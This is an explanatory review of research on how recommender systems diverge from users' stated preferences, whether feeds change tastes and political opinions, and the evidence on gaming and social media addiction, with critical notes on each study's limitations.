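### Films that people rent and don't watch

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) compared people's plans with their behaviour without surveying them, using four months of 2006 records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. Customers kept an ordered queue of films they wanted and could hold up to three discs at a time for as long as they liked. The queue shows what a customer wanted to watch later, and the order in which she returned the discs suggests what she felt like watching once she had them.

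To measure how highbrow each film was, the researchers had 145 American volunteers rate films on how much people *should* watch them, for their long-term value, and how much people *want* to watch them, for immediate enjoyment. They subtracted the second rating from the first to score 500 films in the Quickflix catalogue. A statistical model then used details such as genre and age to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the catalogue. The model explained only 44% of the variation in the original scores, so many of the estimates are rough. Random errors like these would usually hide an effect rather than create one.

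Across 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers, customers kept a film 2% longer for each standard deviation increase in its score, or about six hours on an average rental of 12 days. The difference was modest even between films with extreme scores. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Customers usually returned films in the order they rented them, but they were more likely to reverse that order when the first film was the more highbrow. Among 11,964 pairs rented one after the other, they returned the second film first in 13.3% of cases when the first was more highbrow, and in 11.3% when it was less highbrow. The true effect is likely to be larger, because in some pairs the customer had probably finished the first film before the second arrived.

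Milkman and colleagues think it unlikely that customers kept highbrow films, such as documentaries, longer because they loved them and watched them twice, since these films were slightly less popular. Customers may also have sensibly waited for a free evening to watch a demanding film. But they held highbrow films for less extra time as they gained experience with the service, which would be odd if waiting had been the best choice all along. They may have learned to watch the films sooner, or to stop ordering the ones they would never watch.

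A recommender that treated a quick return as a sign of liking would slightly underestimate how much these customers wanted documentaries when they planned ahead. Correcting this error would change their recommendations only a little.

### Choosing in a hurry

If people choose differently in a rush, a recommender trained on rushed choices will learn those differences. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people's tendency to favour their own group. In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films, knowing that they would get a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned reviewer's name that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

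In the first experiment, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its reviewer belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for participants with plenty of time. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for the others, and neither differed reliably from zero. The evidence that haste increased favouritism among the participants themselves therefore comes only from the first experiment.

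Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on rushed choices was more biased in both experiments. It ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher in the first experiment and 3.3 places higher in the second, compared with about 1 and 1.9 places for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

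The algorithms can be more biased than the people because ranking exaggerates small differences. Suppose people choose 18.5% of the films recommended by their own group and 18% of the others, and the films are otherwise alike. An algorithm that ranks by these averages will put every film in the first set above every film in the second. It will do the same with a difference that arose by chance in its training data, which could explain why the second experiment produced a biased algorithm from participants who showed no clear bias.

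The researchers also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens with an interviewer, who recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. They wanted posts from their own racial group and from other groups about equally, but Facebook ranked own-group posts 1.19 places higher than posts from other groups that they wanted just as much. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus with Muslims, found a gap of 1.11 places.

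The posts people engaged with matched what they wanted less closely than the posts Facebook showed them. Among 104 American users, own-group posts made up 45% of the ten posts they most wanted, 51% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The feed must account for some of that last figure, since people can only react to posts they see.

Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias, which Agan and colleagues attribute to people thinking harder before they add a friend. But the researchers asked participants how familiar each suggested friend was, whereas for posts they asked how much participants wanted to see each one. The News Feed and friend-suggestion algorithms also differ in many other ways. The audits are good evidence that News Feed departs from what people say they want, but much weaker evidence that haste is the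 cause.

### What platforms use besides engagement

Several platforms already collect signals other than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe them, drawing on published evidence, leaked documents and a workshop for 18 people from industry and research. Outsiders can't check much of what the workshop participants reported, but the participants had seen results that companies rarely publish.

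The most direct signal is a survey about a particular item, such as Facebook's question about whether a post was "worth your time". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys like this. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas likes and comments come disproportionately from a small group of very active people.

A platform can only survey users about a tiny fraction of posts, so it has to train a model to predict their answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which is weak. If users considered half of all posts worth their time, and the model predicted that they would approve of half, its predictions would match their answers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

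Survey answers also depend on the wording. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales they tend to choose 4 or 5, which is why YouTube has used a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms tried different wordings until they found one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" for this reason. A survey chosen this way partly measures what the company already thought of the content.

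Even so, these signals can improve a live feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predictions of whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A later test added a model that predicted dislikes, trained on signals such as users closing a post. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

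Buttons and settings let users state their wishes without a survey, but usually only a few per cent of users touch them. Defaults also have a large effect. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, whereas 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures how many people would prefer to hide likes if they thought about it.

*Retention*, meaning whether people keep coming back, reflects effects that clicks don't measure. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse for one group of users by removing some of its quality measures. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Companies typically test a change for only one or two weeks before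 launching it, and a test that short would probably have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

Retention is still a measure of use, though, and people may also come back because of withdrawal or because their friends are there.

Companies could instead ask people how satisfied they are with the platform or with their lives. But changes to ranking typically move measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. The survey could have missed a small effect, and such an experiment also misses any harm that affects both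 groups, for instance because the new ranking changes what people post.

Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could use a small survey to learn which kinds of content people click more than they want to, then rank similar content lower everywhere. If people clicked celebrity gossip far more often than their survey ratings would predict, for example, gossip would need more clicks than other posts to reach the same rank. This method needs far fewer answers than asking about every post, but any bias in those answers would affect the rankings.

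### Measuring what a recommendation cost

Ratings of an item also leave out anything better the person might have done without it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, try to measure this loss for recommendations of places to go.

In Uğurel and Yabe's model, the value of an outing is the enjoyment minus the travel cost. Suppose a recommended restaurant across town gives Alice 5 units of enjoyment at a travel cost of 3, leaving 2. Without the recommendation, she would have gone to a café worth 2.5, so she lost 0.5 by following it. Uğurel and Yabe call the average of such losses, among people who lost out, the *over-recommendation cost*. They measure *regret* against the best place available. If a park that Alice never considered would have been worth 4, her regret is 2, though only 0.5 of that is due to the recommendation.

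A simulation compared policies in a city with 250 invented travellers. One filter removed places that were too likely to leave a traveller worse off than staying at home. Another removed those with high expected regret. If nothing passed the filter, the recommender made no suggestion and the traveller chose for herself.

| Policy | Average value of an outing | Travellers worse off than with their own choice | Average loss among them |
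|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | – | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 39.7% | 0.387 |
| Filter for likely benefit | 0.231 | 32.2% | 0.383 |
| Filter for regret | 0.242 | 31.3% | 0.351 |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 27.8% | 0.375 |

The standard recommender left almost as many travellers worse off as better off (39.7% against 43.8%), although they had all chosen to follow it. Counting accepted recommendations would have classed all of those outings as successes. The regret filter reduced the share of travellers harmed by about a fifth and closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge. Uğurel and Yabe give higher figures in their text, roughly 30% and two thirds, which don't match their tables.

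The filter worked best when it removed only the most regrettable suggestions. Stricter versions too often left travellers to choose for themselves, and their own choices were worse on average.

No real person took part, so the percentages depend on the assumed tastes and travel costs. The measure is still useful, because a real platform could estimate an average version of it by withholding recommendations from a random group and later asking everyone how their evening went. Uğurel and Yabe consider this difficult at scale for ethical and commercial reasons, but platforms already keep groups of users on older versions of their feeds for months. A platform could not measure Alice's own loss this way, because she can't spend the same evening both with and without recommendations.

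### How well the results stand up to objections

Participants in the Twitter study probably did dislike the algorithm's political tweets, rather than saying so to sound respectable. If they had wanted to sound respectable, they should have rejected hostile tweets in general, yet they said they wanted tweets attacking their opponents. This evidence is limited to Twitter in early 2023 and to a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

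This objection applies more strongly to the Facebook audits. Agan and colleagues reply that none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed that the study was about bias, and that participants would have to keep a running tally over 60 posts to hide a preference for their own group. But a participant could instead be a little generous to each post from another group, especially with an interviewer watching. The film rental data avoid this problem because nobody questioned the customers.

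The Quickflix records show that customers' behaviour differed from their plans, but not that customers would have been better off following those plans, since reflection can be mistaken too.

Some of these answers also involve little reflection. Someone who rates twenty tweets in a row thinks about each for a few seconds, perhaps no longer than she would in her feed. A better test would be to ask people again a week later, or after showing them a summary of how they had spent their time.

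People endorse much of what they engage with. Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and posts that Facebook users wanted more of tended to appear higher in their feeds. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than passive ones. The evidence therefore favours correcting engagement signals where they are known to mislead, as with political posts, over abandoning them. A feed based on surveys alone might serve people worse, because the predictions it relies on can have a correlation as low as 0.2.

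A feed can also change what people endorse, in which case Alice's clicks and her answers will agree. To detect this, researchers have to measure her taste before and after the feed has had time to change it.

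## Field evidence that recommenders change tastes

Suppose Alice finished 40% of the tennis clips in her feed in January and finishes 60% of them in June. She may have come to like tennis more, or the recommender may have got better at picking tennis clips she likes. For example, she may have always finished 60% of short rallies and 20% of full matches. If her feed went from equal numbers of each to only rallies, her completion rate would rise from 40% to 60% even though her taste hadn't changed.

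An analyst who noticed the difference between rallies and matches could compare rallies with rallies and matches with matches. But a recommender can pick up distinctions that nobody has labelled, such as a commentator's voice, and Alice can watch a given clip for the first time only once. Both processes can also happen together, as in the feedback loop that Kalimeris and colleagues model.

Researchers have used automated accounts to see where YouTube's recommendations lead. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of 100,000 such accounts that concluded that the recommender directed right-wing users to extreme videos. In another audit, accounts with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations soon became moderate too. Automated accounts have no tastes,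 so these audits show that recommendations can change a lot without any change in what a person likes.

An experiment can separate the two explanations if it randomly assigns people to different feeds, so both groups start with the same tastes on average. It also needs a measure of taste that doesn't depend on what each feed offers, such as a survey or a choice from the same menu. Any difference between the groups should last after the treatment ends, because someone who is sick of tennis after an hour of it may be happy to watch more the next day. The researchers should also reset what the recommender has learned, or the two groups will keep getting different feeds. Requiring the difference to last is demanding, since a real taste can fade once the feed stops encouraging it.

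### A better recommender at Netflix

The largest of these experiments meets only the first condition. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix at the time, studied 8.56 million of its subscribers over 60 days in early 2025 (*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, 2026). One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during the period.

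The improved recommender moved recommendations away from the most-played 5% of titles, mainly towards titles between the 50th and 95th percentiles. The least-played half hardly gained. The chance that two randomly chosen recommendations were for the same title fell by 5.7%, and the chance that two randomly chosen plays were of the same title fell by 1.2%.

Viewing time rose by 0.37%, or about 13 seconds for someone who watches an hour a day. People played 1.2% more distinct titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. The average title they played was about as good a match as before, judging by how long they watched and how they rated it. Some of these measures of match fell slightly, perhaps because people tried titles they would otherwise have skipped.

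Aridor and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each person's liking for each title is fixed. A recommender with too little data on a less popular title recommends hits instead, and a better recommender needs less data to find the people who would enjoy that title. Serving existing tastes better therefore explains the results without any change in taste.

The experiment doesn't rule out cultivation, though. If watching a Korean thriller gives people a taste for Korean thrillers, a recommender that shows more of them will also increase plays. The effects on engagement stayed stable or grew over the 60 days, which could mean that tastes were developing, but Netflix also kept adding improvements. A better test would be to give both groups the same homepage afterwards and check whether they still chose differently. Netflix could also compare what the two groups typed into the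 search bar, since people with a new taste should sometimes search for titles that match it.

### The same comics in a different order

In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) dealt with the problem of changing content by showing everyone the same items. Crowdworkers read 50 comics in under half an hour and rated each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: two political ones, one about family life, one about office life and one made up of gags.

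The test of whether preferences change used two fixed sequences of comics. Forty people saw the series in rotation, and 38 saw ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. If tastes were fixed, the order shouldn't have affected the average ratings.

Ratings were higher in the rotating sequence by 0.57 points for the liberal political series, 0.45 for the conservative one and 0.29 for the family one. The differences for the other two series were too small to distinguish from zero. Each comic was new, so this is some evidence about the effect of repeating a category. Most laboratory work on exposure repeats a single item.

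But the evidence is weaker than the published confidence intervals suggest. They come from resampling the ratings at each step separately, which ignores that some people rate everything highly. The gap between the groups averaged 0.3 points per comic, or about 15 points over all 50 comics. The reported ranges suggest individual totals ran from about 200 to 425, and with that much variation, a 15-point gap could easily be chance.

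People who read comics less than daily preferred the rotating sequence in all five series, by 0.55 to 1.47 points, while daily readers preferred the blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Perhaps occasional readers tire of a series sooner. But each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people, so a few generous raters could have shifted all five series in the same direction.

Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that anyone had acquired a lasting taste. The participants rated the comics once, in a single sitting, and few people read 50 comics at a time. The study is evidence that ratings depend on what came before, whereas standard bandit algorithms treat them as independent. It is weaker evidence for any particular account of how tastes change.

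### Twenty minutes of slanted recommendations

Experiments on political feeds measure something outside the feed, namely people's stated opinions. A political opinion isn't the same as a taste for a kind of content, but a recommender could change both by repeatedly showing someone one side of an argument.

Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across four studies, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for an average of 23 minutes. In the first three studies, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more. A "slanted" recommender offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the other side, while a "balanced" recommender offered two from each side.

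The slanted recommender raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Because the recommendations differed, choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points. A researcher with only the viewing logs might have mistaken the shift in viewing for growing partisanship.

Opinions hardly changed. The first three studies could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the minimum wage, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth study, participants could not choose their videos, and some were assigned a sequence that became more extreme.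 This also did not produce the substantial polarisation that critics of YouTube had predicted.

The studies' measure of opinion was sensitive enough to detect other effects. The choice of a liberal or a conservative first video affected moderates' views, in some cases by two or three times the smallest recommender effect that the studies could detect. The null results are therefore good evidence that one session with a slanted recommender does little to change opinions on these two issues. They don't show what happens when people return to such a recommender every day, or whether a small group is unusually easy to influence.

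### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

In 2020, researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the change substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms and increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw. Over the three months of the study, it didn't significantly change their views on issues, their political knowledge or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

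This doesn't show that the algorithm had never influenced them, because turning it off wouldn't remove any lasting taste it had already given them. To test for that influence, researchers also need to turn an algorithm on for people who haven't been using it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did both. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active users of X in the United States to its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

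| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The only statistically significant effects in the table are the first four for switching the algorithm on. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

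The asymmetry might be due to differences between the people in the two comparisons. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. A lack of data doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the comparison that switched the algorithm off had about three times as many people.

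Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow such activists. Data from a small group who installed a browser extension suggest that, if they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the control group's feed. People who switched the algorithm off largely kept following the accounts they already followed.

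A seemingly lasting change in a person's opinions may depend partly on the accounts she still follows. Suppose Alice starts following an activist because the algorithm suggested him, then goes back to the chronological feed. She still sees his posts every day, and they may maintain her new opinions. If she lost her list of followed accounts, her opinions might drift back.

Following an account is also ambiguous evidence of a new taste. Alice may have always enjoyed that sort of commentary but never come across the activist before. The change in opinions is harder to explain as discovery, because people were asked about events that were prominent in the news. But participants were still using their assigned feeds when they took the final survey, so it can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

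Affective polarisation can change during a short experiment. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Changing how prominently these posts appeared altered users' affective polarisation. This treatment targeted the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party, whereas a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

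### From weeks to years

The effects on opinions in the X experiment are small by the usual conventions. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Scaling the seven-week effect up to a decade would assume that it keeps growing at the same rate.

The exposure models earlier in the report suggest why this is unsafe. Suppose a feed moves a person's opinion towards an eventual level, closing a fixed share of the remaining gap each week. After seven weeks, 92% of the change has happened if that share is 30%, but only 7% if it is 1%. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations at seven weeks could therefore eventually reach about 0.13 or about 1.8 standard deviations.

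Measuring opinions more than once would help distinguish the fast case from the slow one. After another seven weeks, the effect would still be about 0.13 in the fast case but would have nearly doubled to 0.23 in the slow one.

Null results have the same weakness. If an effect would eventually reach 0.2 standard deviations but closed 1% of the remaining gap each week, it would be only 0.024 standard deviations after three months, too small for the Facebook experiment to detect reliably. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

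Participants in these experiments have also had years of earlier exposure. If most of the change happened in their first months on a platform, an experiment on established users will find little change, however large the original effect was. Participants' friends also keep using the ordinary feed, so an experiment on individuals misses any influence that reaches them through other people.

A platform could avoid several of these problems by randomly assigning new users to different recommenders when they join and keeping each user on the same one for a year or more. It could survey them beforehand and at intervals afterwards, then show everyone the same unfamiliar items, using a recommender with no record of their past choices. If the groups kept choosing differently for months, that would be strong evidence that the recommenders had changed their tastes.

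## Is digital addiction real, and how large is the harm?

A feed could change Alice's tastes without addicting or harming her. People who argue about "digital addiction" often mean different things by it. A psychiatrist wants to know whether Alice has lost control of her use and whether it is damaging her life. An economist may ask how many of her minutes on the app she would rather have spent elsewhere. A parent mostly wants to know whether the app makes a child miserable. Alice could waste an hour a day without being ill or unhappy, or lose sleep over something she read during just 20 minutes on an app at bedtime.

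### What counts as a disorder

The World Health Organization (WHO) includes gaming disorder in the ICD-11, the current edition of its catalogue of diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person has the disorder if she has impaired control over gaming, increasingly puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair her family life, education, work or another important area of life, normally for at least 12 months. The definition sets no number of hours, so someone who plays five hours a day without such impairment doesn't have the disorder.

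The American Psychiatric Association is more cautious. In 2013 its manual, the DSM-5, listed "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further research. The association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) confirms that the disorder still has this status, which it shares with caffeine use disorder.

The two definitions also use different criteria. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, explain that the ICD-11 leaves out withdrawal, tolerance (needing to play more for the same effect), lying about play and playing to escape a bad mood. Keen players with no disorder often lie about play or use it to escape a bad mood, so the ICD-11 should produce fewer false alarms, though it may also miss some people who need help.

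Neither manual contains a diagnosis of social media addiction, and *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?* notes that there are no recognised criteria for it. A study's estimate of the percentage of people addicted to social media therefore depends on its questionnaire and cutoff score.

### The case against the diagnosis

*Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (Billieux et al., 2015) warned that researchers had proposed so many new addictions that people would stop taking the field seriously. Researchers usually took the symptoms of drug addiction, replaced the drug with an activity, and counted how many people reported those symptoms. Billieux et al. wanted researchers to study the psychological processes behind excessive behaviour instead of applying lists of criteria.

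The following year, 26 scholars sent the WHO a letter asking it to drop gaming disorder from the draft ICD-11. Aarseth, Bean and colleagues (2017), in *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder*, published the letter. They accept that some gamers have serious problems but object to treating these as a new disorder, for several reasons:

- Clinical studies are scarce and small, and some survey respondents give extreme answers as a joke.
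- The criteria come from drug use and gambling, so they can make ordinary enthusiasm look like illness. A child who thinks about a game all day may simply like it.
- Many patients have other disorders, and gaming may be their way of coping.
- A diagnosis could stigmatise healthy children and lend support to the military-style "gaming-addiction camps" that already exist in some countries.

Joke answers can greatly distort estimates of a rare condition's prevalence. Suppose 10 people in a sample of 1,000 have the disorder and another 20 choose every extreme answer as a joke. The measured rate would be 3%, when the true rate is 1%. The American Psychiatric Association's worldwide estimate for internet gaming disorder is 2% to 3%, which is low enough for a few joke answers to make a large difference.

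In *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder*, one of the replies to the letter, a group led by Joël Billieux argued that the ICD-11 protects healthy gamers by requiring that gaming impair a person's functioning. Billieux had also led the 2015 warning, but one of his co-authors on it, Adriano Schimmenti, signed the letter. People who agreed that the field was inventing too many addictions could still disagree about gaming disorder.

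Billieux's reply largely answers the worry about enthusiasts, if doctors apply the impairment requirement strictly. It is a weaker answer to the point about coping, because a depressed teenager who plays all night and fails his exams is certainly impaired, but depression may have caused both the gaming and the failure. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore whose statistical model fitted that explanation better. They also describe brain-imaging studies that found similarities between gaming disorder and drug or gambling addiction, and differences in brain connectivity that disappeared after successful treatment. Such similarities give some support to the diagnosis, but they don't show which problem came first.

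The diagnosis is also unstable. In another study that Musetti and colleagues review, 60.4% of diagnosed participants had a different diagnostic status a year later. Many of them had mild cases, which may come and go more easily. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary. A temporary problem can still do a lot of damage, such as causing a student to fail a school year, but the chance that a mild case will pass gives doctors a reason to wait before treating it.

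Opinion remains divided, partly by profession. According to Musetti and colleagues, most clinically oriented psychiatrists and psychologists supported the diagnosis, while many of its opponents were media psychologists. Some of the disagreement may arise because clinicians mostly see people who are in trouble, whereas media psychologists mostly survey people who aren't.

### How many people are addicted to social media?

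Researchers often measure social media addiction with the Bergen scale, a questionnaire covering six symptoms: preoccupation, tolerance, use to change one's mood, relapse, withdrawal, and conflict with other people or activities. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood used it in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025). Among 380 American adults who used Instagram, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to it, but only about 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction.

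This is good evidence that people use the word more freely than psychologists do. The 2% figure is less certain. It represents about eight people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. It also has the weakness that Aarseth and colleagues criticise, because the symptoms come from research on drugs. If withdrawal and tolerance are the wrong things to ask about, a low score doesn't prove that someone is in control. The participants were also adults, so the result is weak evidence about 13-year-olds.

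Some symptoms are much more informative than others. *Gaming and Social Media Addiction in University Students* found that 2.9% of its participants met its criteria for a social media disorder and 1.0% met those for internet gaming disorder. Nearly all of these students reported symptoms of heavy involvement, but so did many students who didn't meet the criteria. Students who met the criteria were less likely to report negative consequences than heavy involvement, but students who did report such consequences often met the criteria.

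An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 29 of 1,000 students meet the criteria for the disorder. If 26 of them think about social media a lot, but so do 194 of the other students, only 12% of the preoccupied students have the disorder. If social media has damaged a close relationship for 12 of the 29 and 10 of the others, 55% of the students with that symptom have the disorder. A questionnaire that gives both symptoms equal weight will tend to count enthusiasts as addicts.

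In a second study, Anderson and Wood asked some Instagram users to think about their use as an addiction before answering questions about it. These users felt less in control and guiltier than a group that answered the same questions without the prompt. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) concluded that researchers should speak of habit or problematic use, and that treatments for addiction may not work for most heavy users. The experiment supports the advice about wording more than the claim about treatment, because nobody in it received treatment. It also measured how people felt immediately after the prompt, so the effect may not last.

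### Use that people would rather not have

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems, without requiring consequences such as a failed exam or a lost job. Habit formation means that using an app more today increases demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means using it more than one would have chosen in advance.

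Their experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. A tracking app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment used two independently assigned treatments to separate habit from self-control.

The bonus treatment paid people to cut down for three weeks. They received $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use below a benchmark, up to $150. Anyone might use an app less for money, so the drop during those weeks is not evidence for or against addiction. Habit can be tested after the payments stop, because people with a habit should then find the apps less attractive for a while, whereas people without one should go straight back to their old level of use.

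The limit treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. These limits took effect the next day and in most cases could not be overridden immediately. Nobody paid people to set them. A person who always uses her phone exactly as much as she planned gains nothing from such a limit, so choosing to set one is evidence of a self-control problem.

| Treatment and period | Change in daily use |
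|---|---|
| Bonus, three weeks of payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, first three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, next three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Limits, average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

Of the people who could set limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks.

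People also seemed to know about their habits without acting on that knowledge. The bonus group learned about the payments three weeks in advance and correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. People who fully considered how today's use affects tomorrow's would have started cutting down early, to make the paid weeks easier. The bonus group's early response was only 12% of what the model predicts for such people.

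### From 22 minutes to 31 per cent

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing self-control problems altogether would eventually cut it by 48 minutes, or 31%. The difference comes from habit, because using the apps less makes them less tempting later.

A simplified calculation assumes that people ignore the future entirely when they decide how much to use the apps. The 56-minute drop during the bonus led to a 19-minute drop in the next period, so about 34% of a change carries over directly. The drop in the period after that was 12 minutes. The 19-minute drop should account for 34% of 19, or about 6.4 minutes, so the other 5.6 minutes must come directly from the original 56-minute drop, which is 10% of it. If the direct influence keeps shrinking at the same rate, the weights are 0.34, 0.10, 0.03 and so on, and they add up to about 0.48.

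Now suppose a permanent remedy removes 22 minutes of unwanted use in every period. In the long run, the total reduction equals those 22 minutes plus the effect of earlier reductions:

reduction = 22 + 0.48 × reduction.

The solution is about 42 minutes. The full model, which lets people take some account of the future, gives 48.

The first 22 minutes are therefore close to a direct measurement, while the rest depends on the model's assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade, which Allcott and colleagues mention. The lasting effect of the bonus might also reflect learning rather than a fading habit. For instance, some people might have discovered that they preferred an evening walk. An effect of that kind might not grow with time.

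Other features of the experiment could have made the estimate too low or too high. It is too low if the limits removed only part of the self-control problem, because the calculation treats them as removing all of it. But participants were asked about their ideal use in the survey and then encouraged to set limits to match, which probably made the limits more effective than an ordinary phone setting would be. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, and the participants weren't representative. Reweighting the sample to resemble the adult population increased the estimate.

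The estimate is that self-control problems account for 31% of the minutes, not that 31% of people are addicts. The six apps include web browsers, so some of the minutes weren't spent on social media, and they don't include TikTok. The economists' policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), relies on the same experiment, so the estimate still describes phone use in 2020.

Forty-eight minutes a day adds up to more than 290 hours a year, which is a considerable loss if people would rather have spent them on something else. The bonus group, which cut some of those hours, found it easier to concentrate and avoid distraction, but the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero.

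### Paying people to leave

Deactivation trials measure harm more directly, by paying randomly chosen users to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. If well-being follows a bell curve, there is about a 52.5% chance that a random person who left would feel better than a random person who stayed.

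*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports a much larger trial, run with more than 35,000 users before the 2020 presidential election. People who stayed away for six weeks reported a better emotional state than people who stayed away for only the first week. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25.

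These average benefits are small. The estimates may be slightly too high, because participants knew they had left and may have expected to feel better, and because reading Facebook can be unpleasant in the weeks before an election. They may also be too low, because each person left while their friends stayed. Leaving together could feel quite different, as with the students who wished TikTok didn't exist. A few weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of years of use, although craving and low mood during abstinence seem to be mild for most people.

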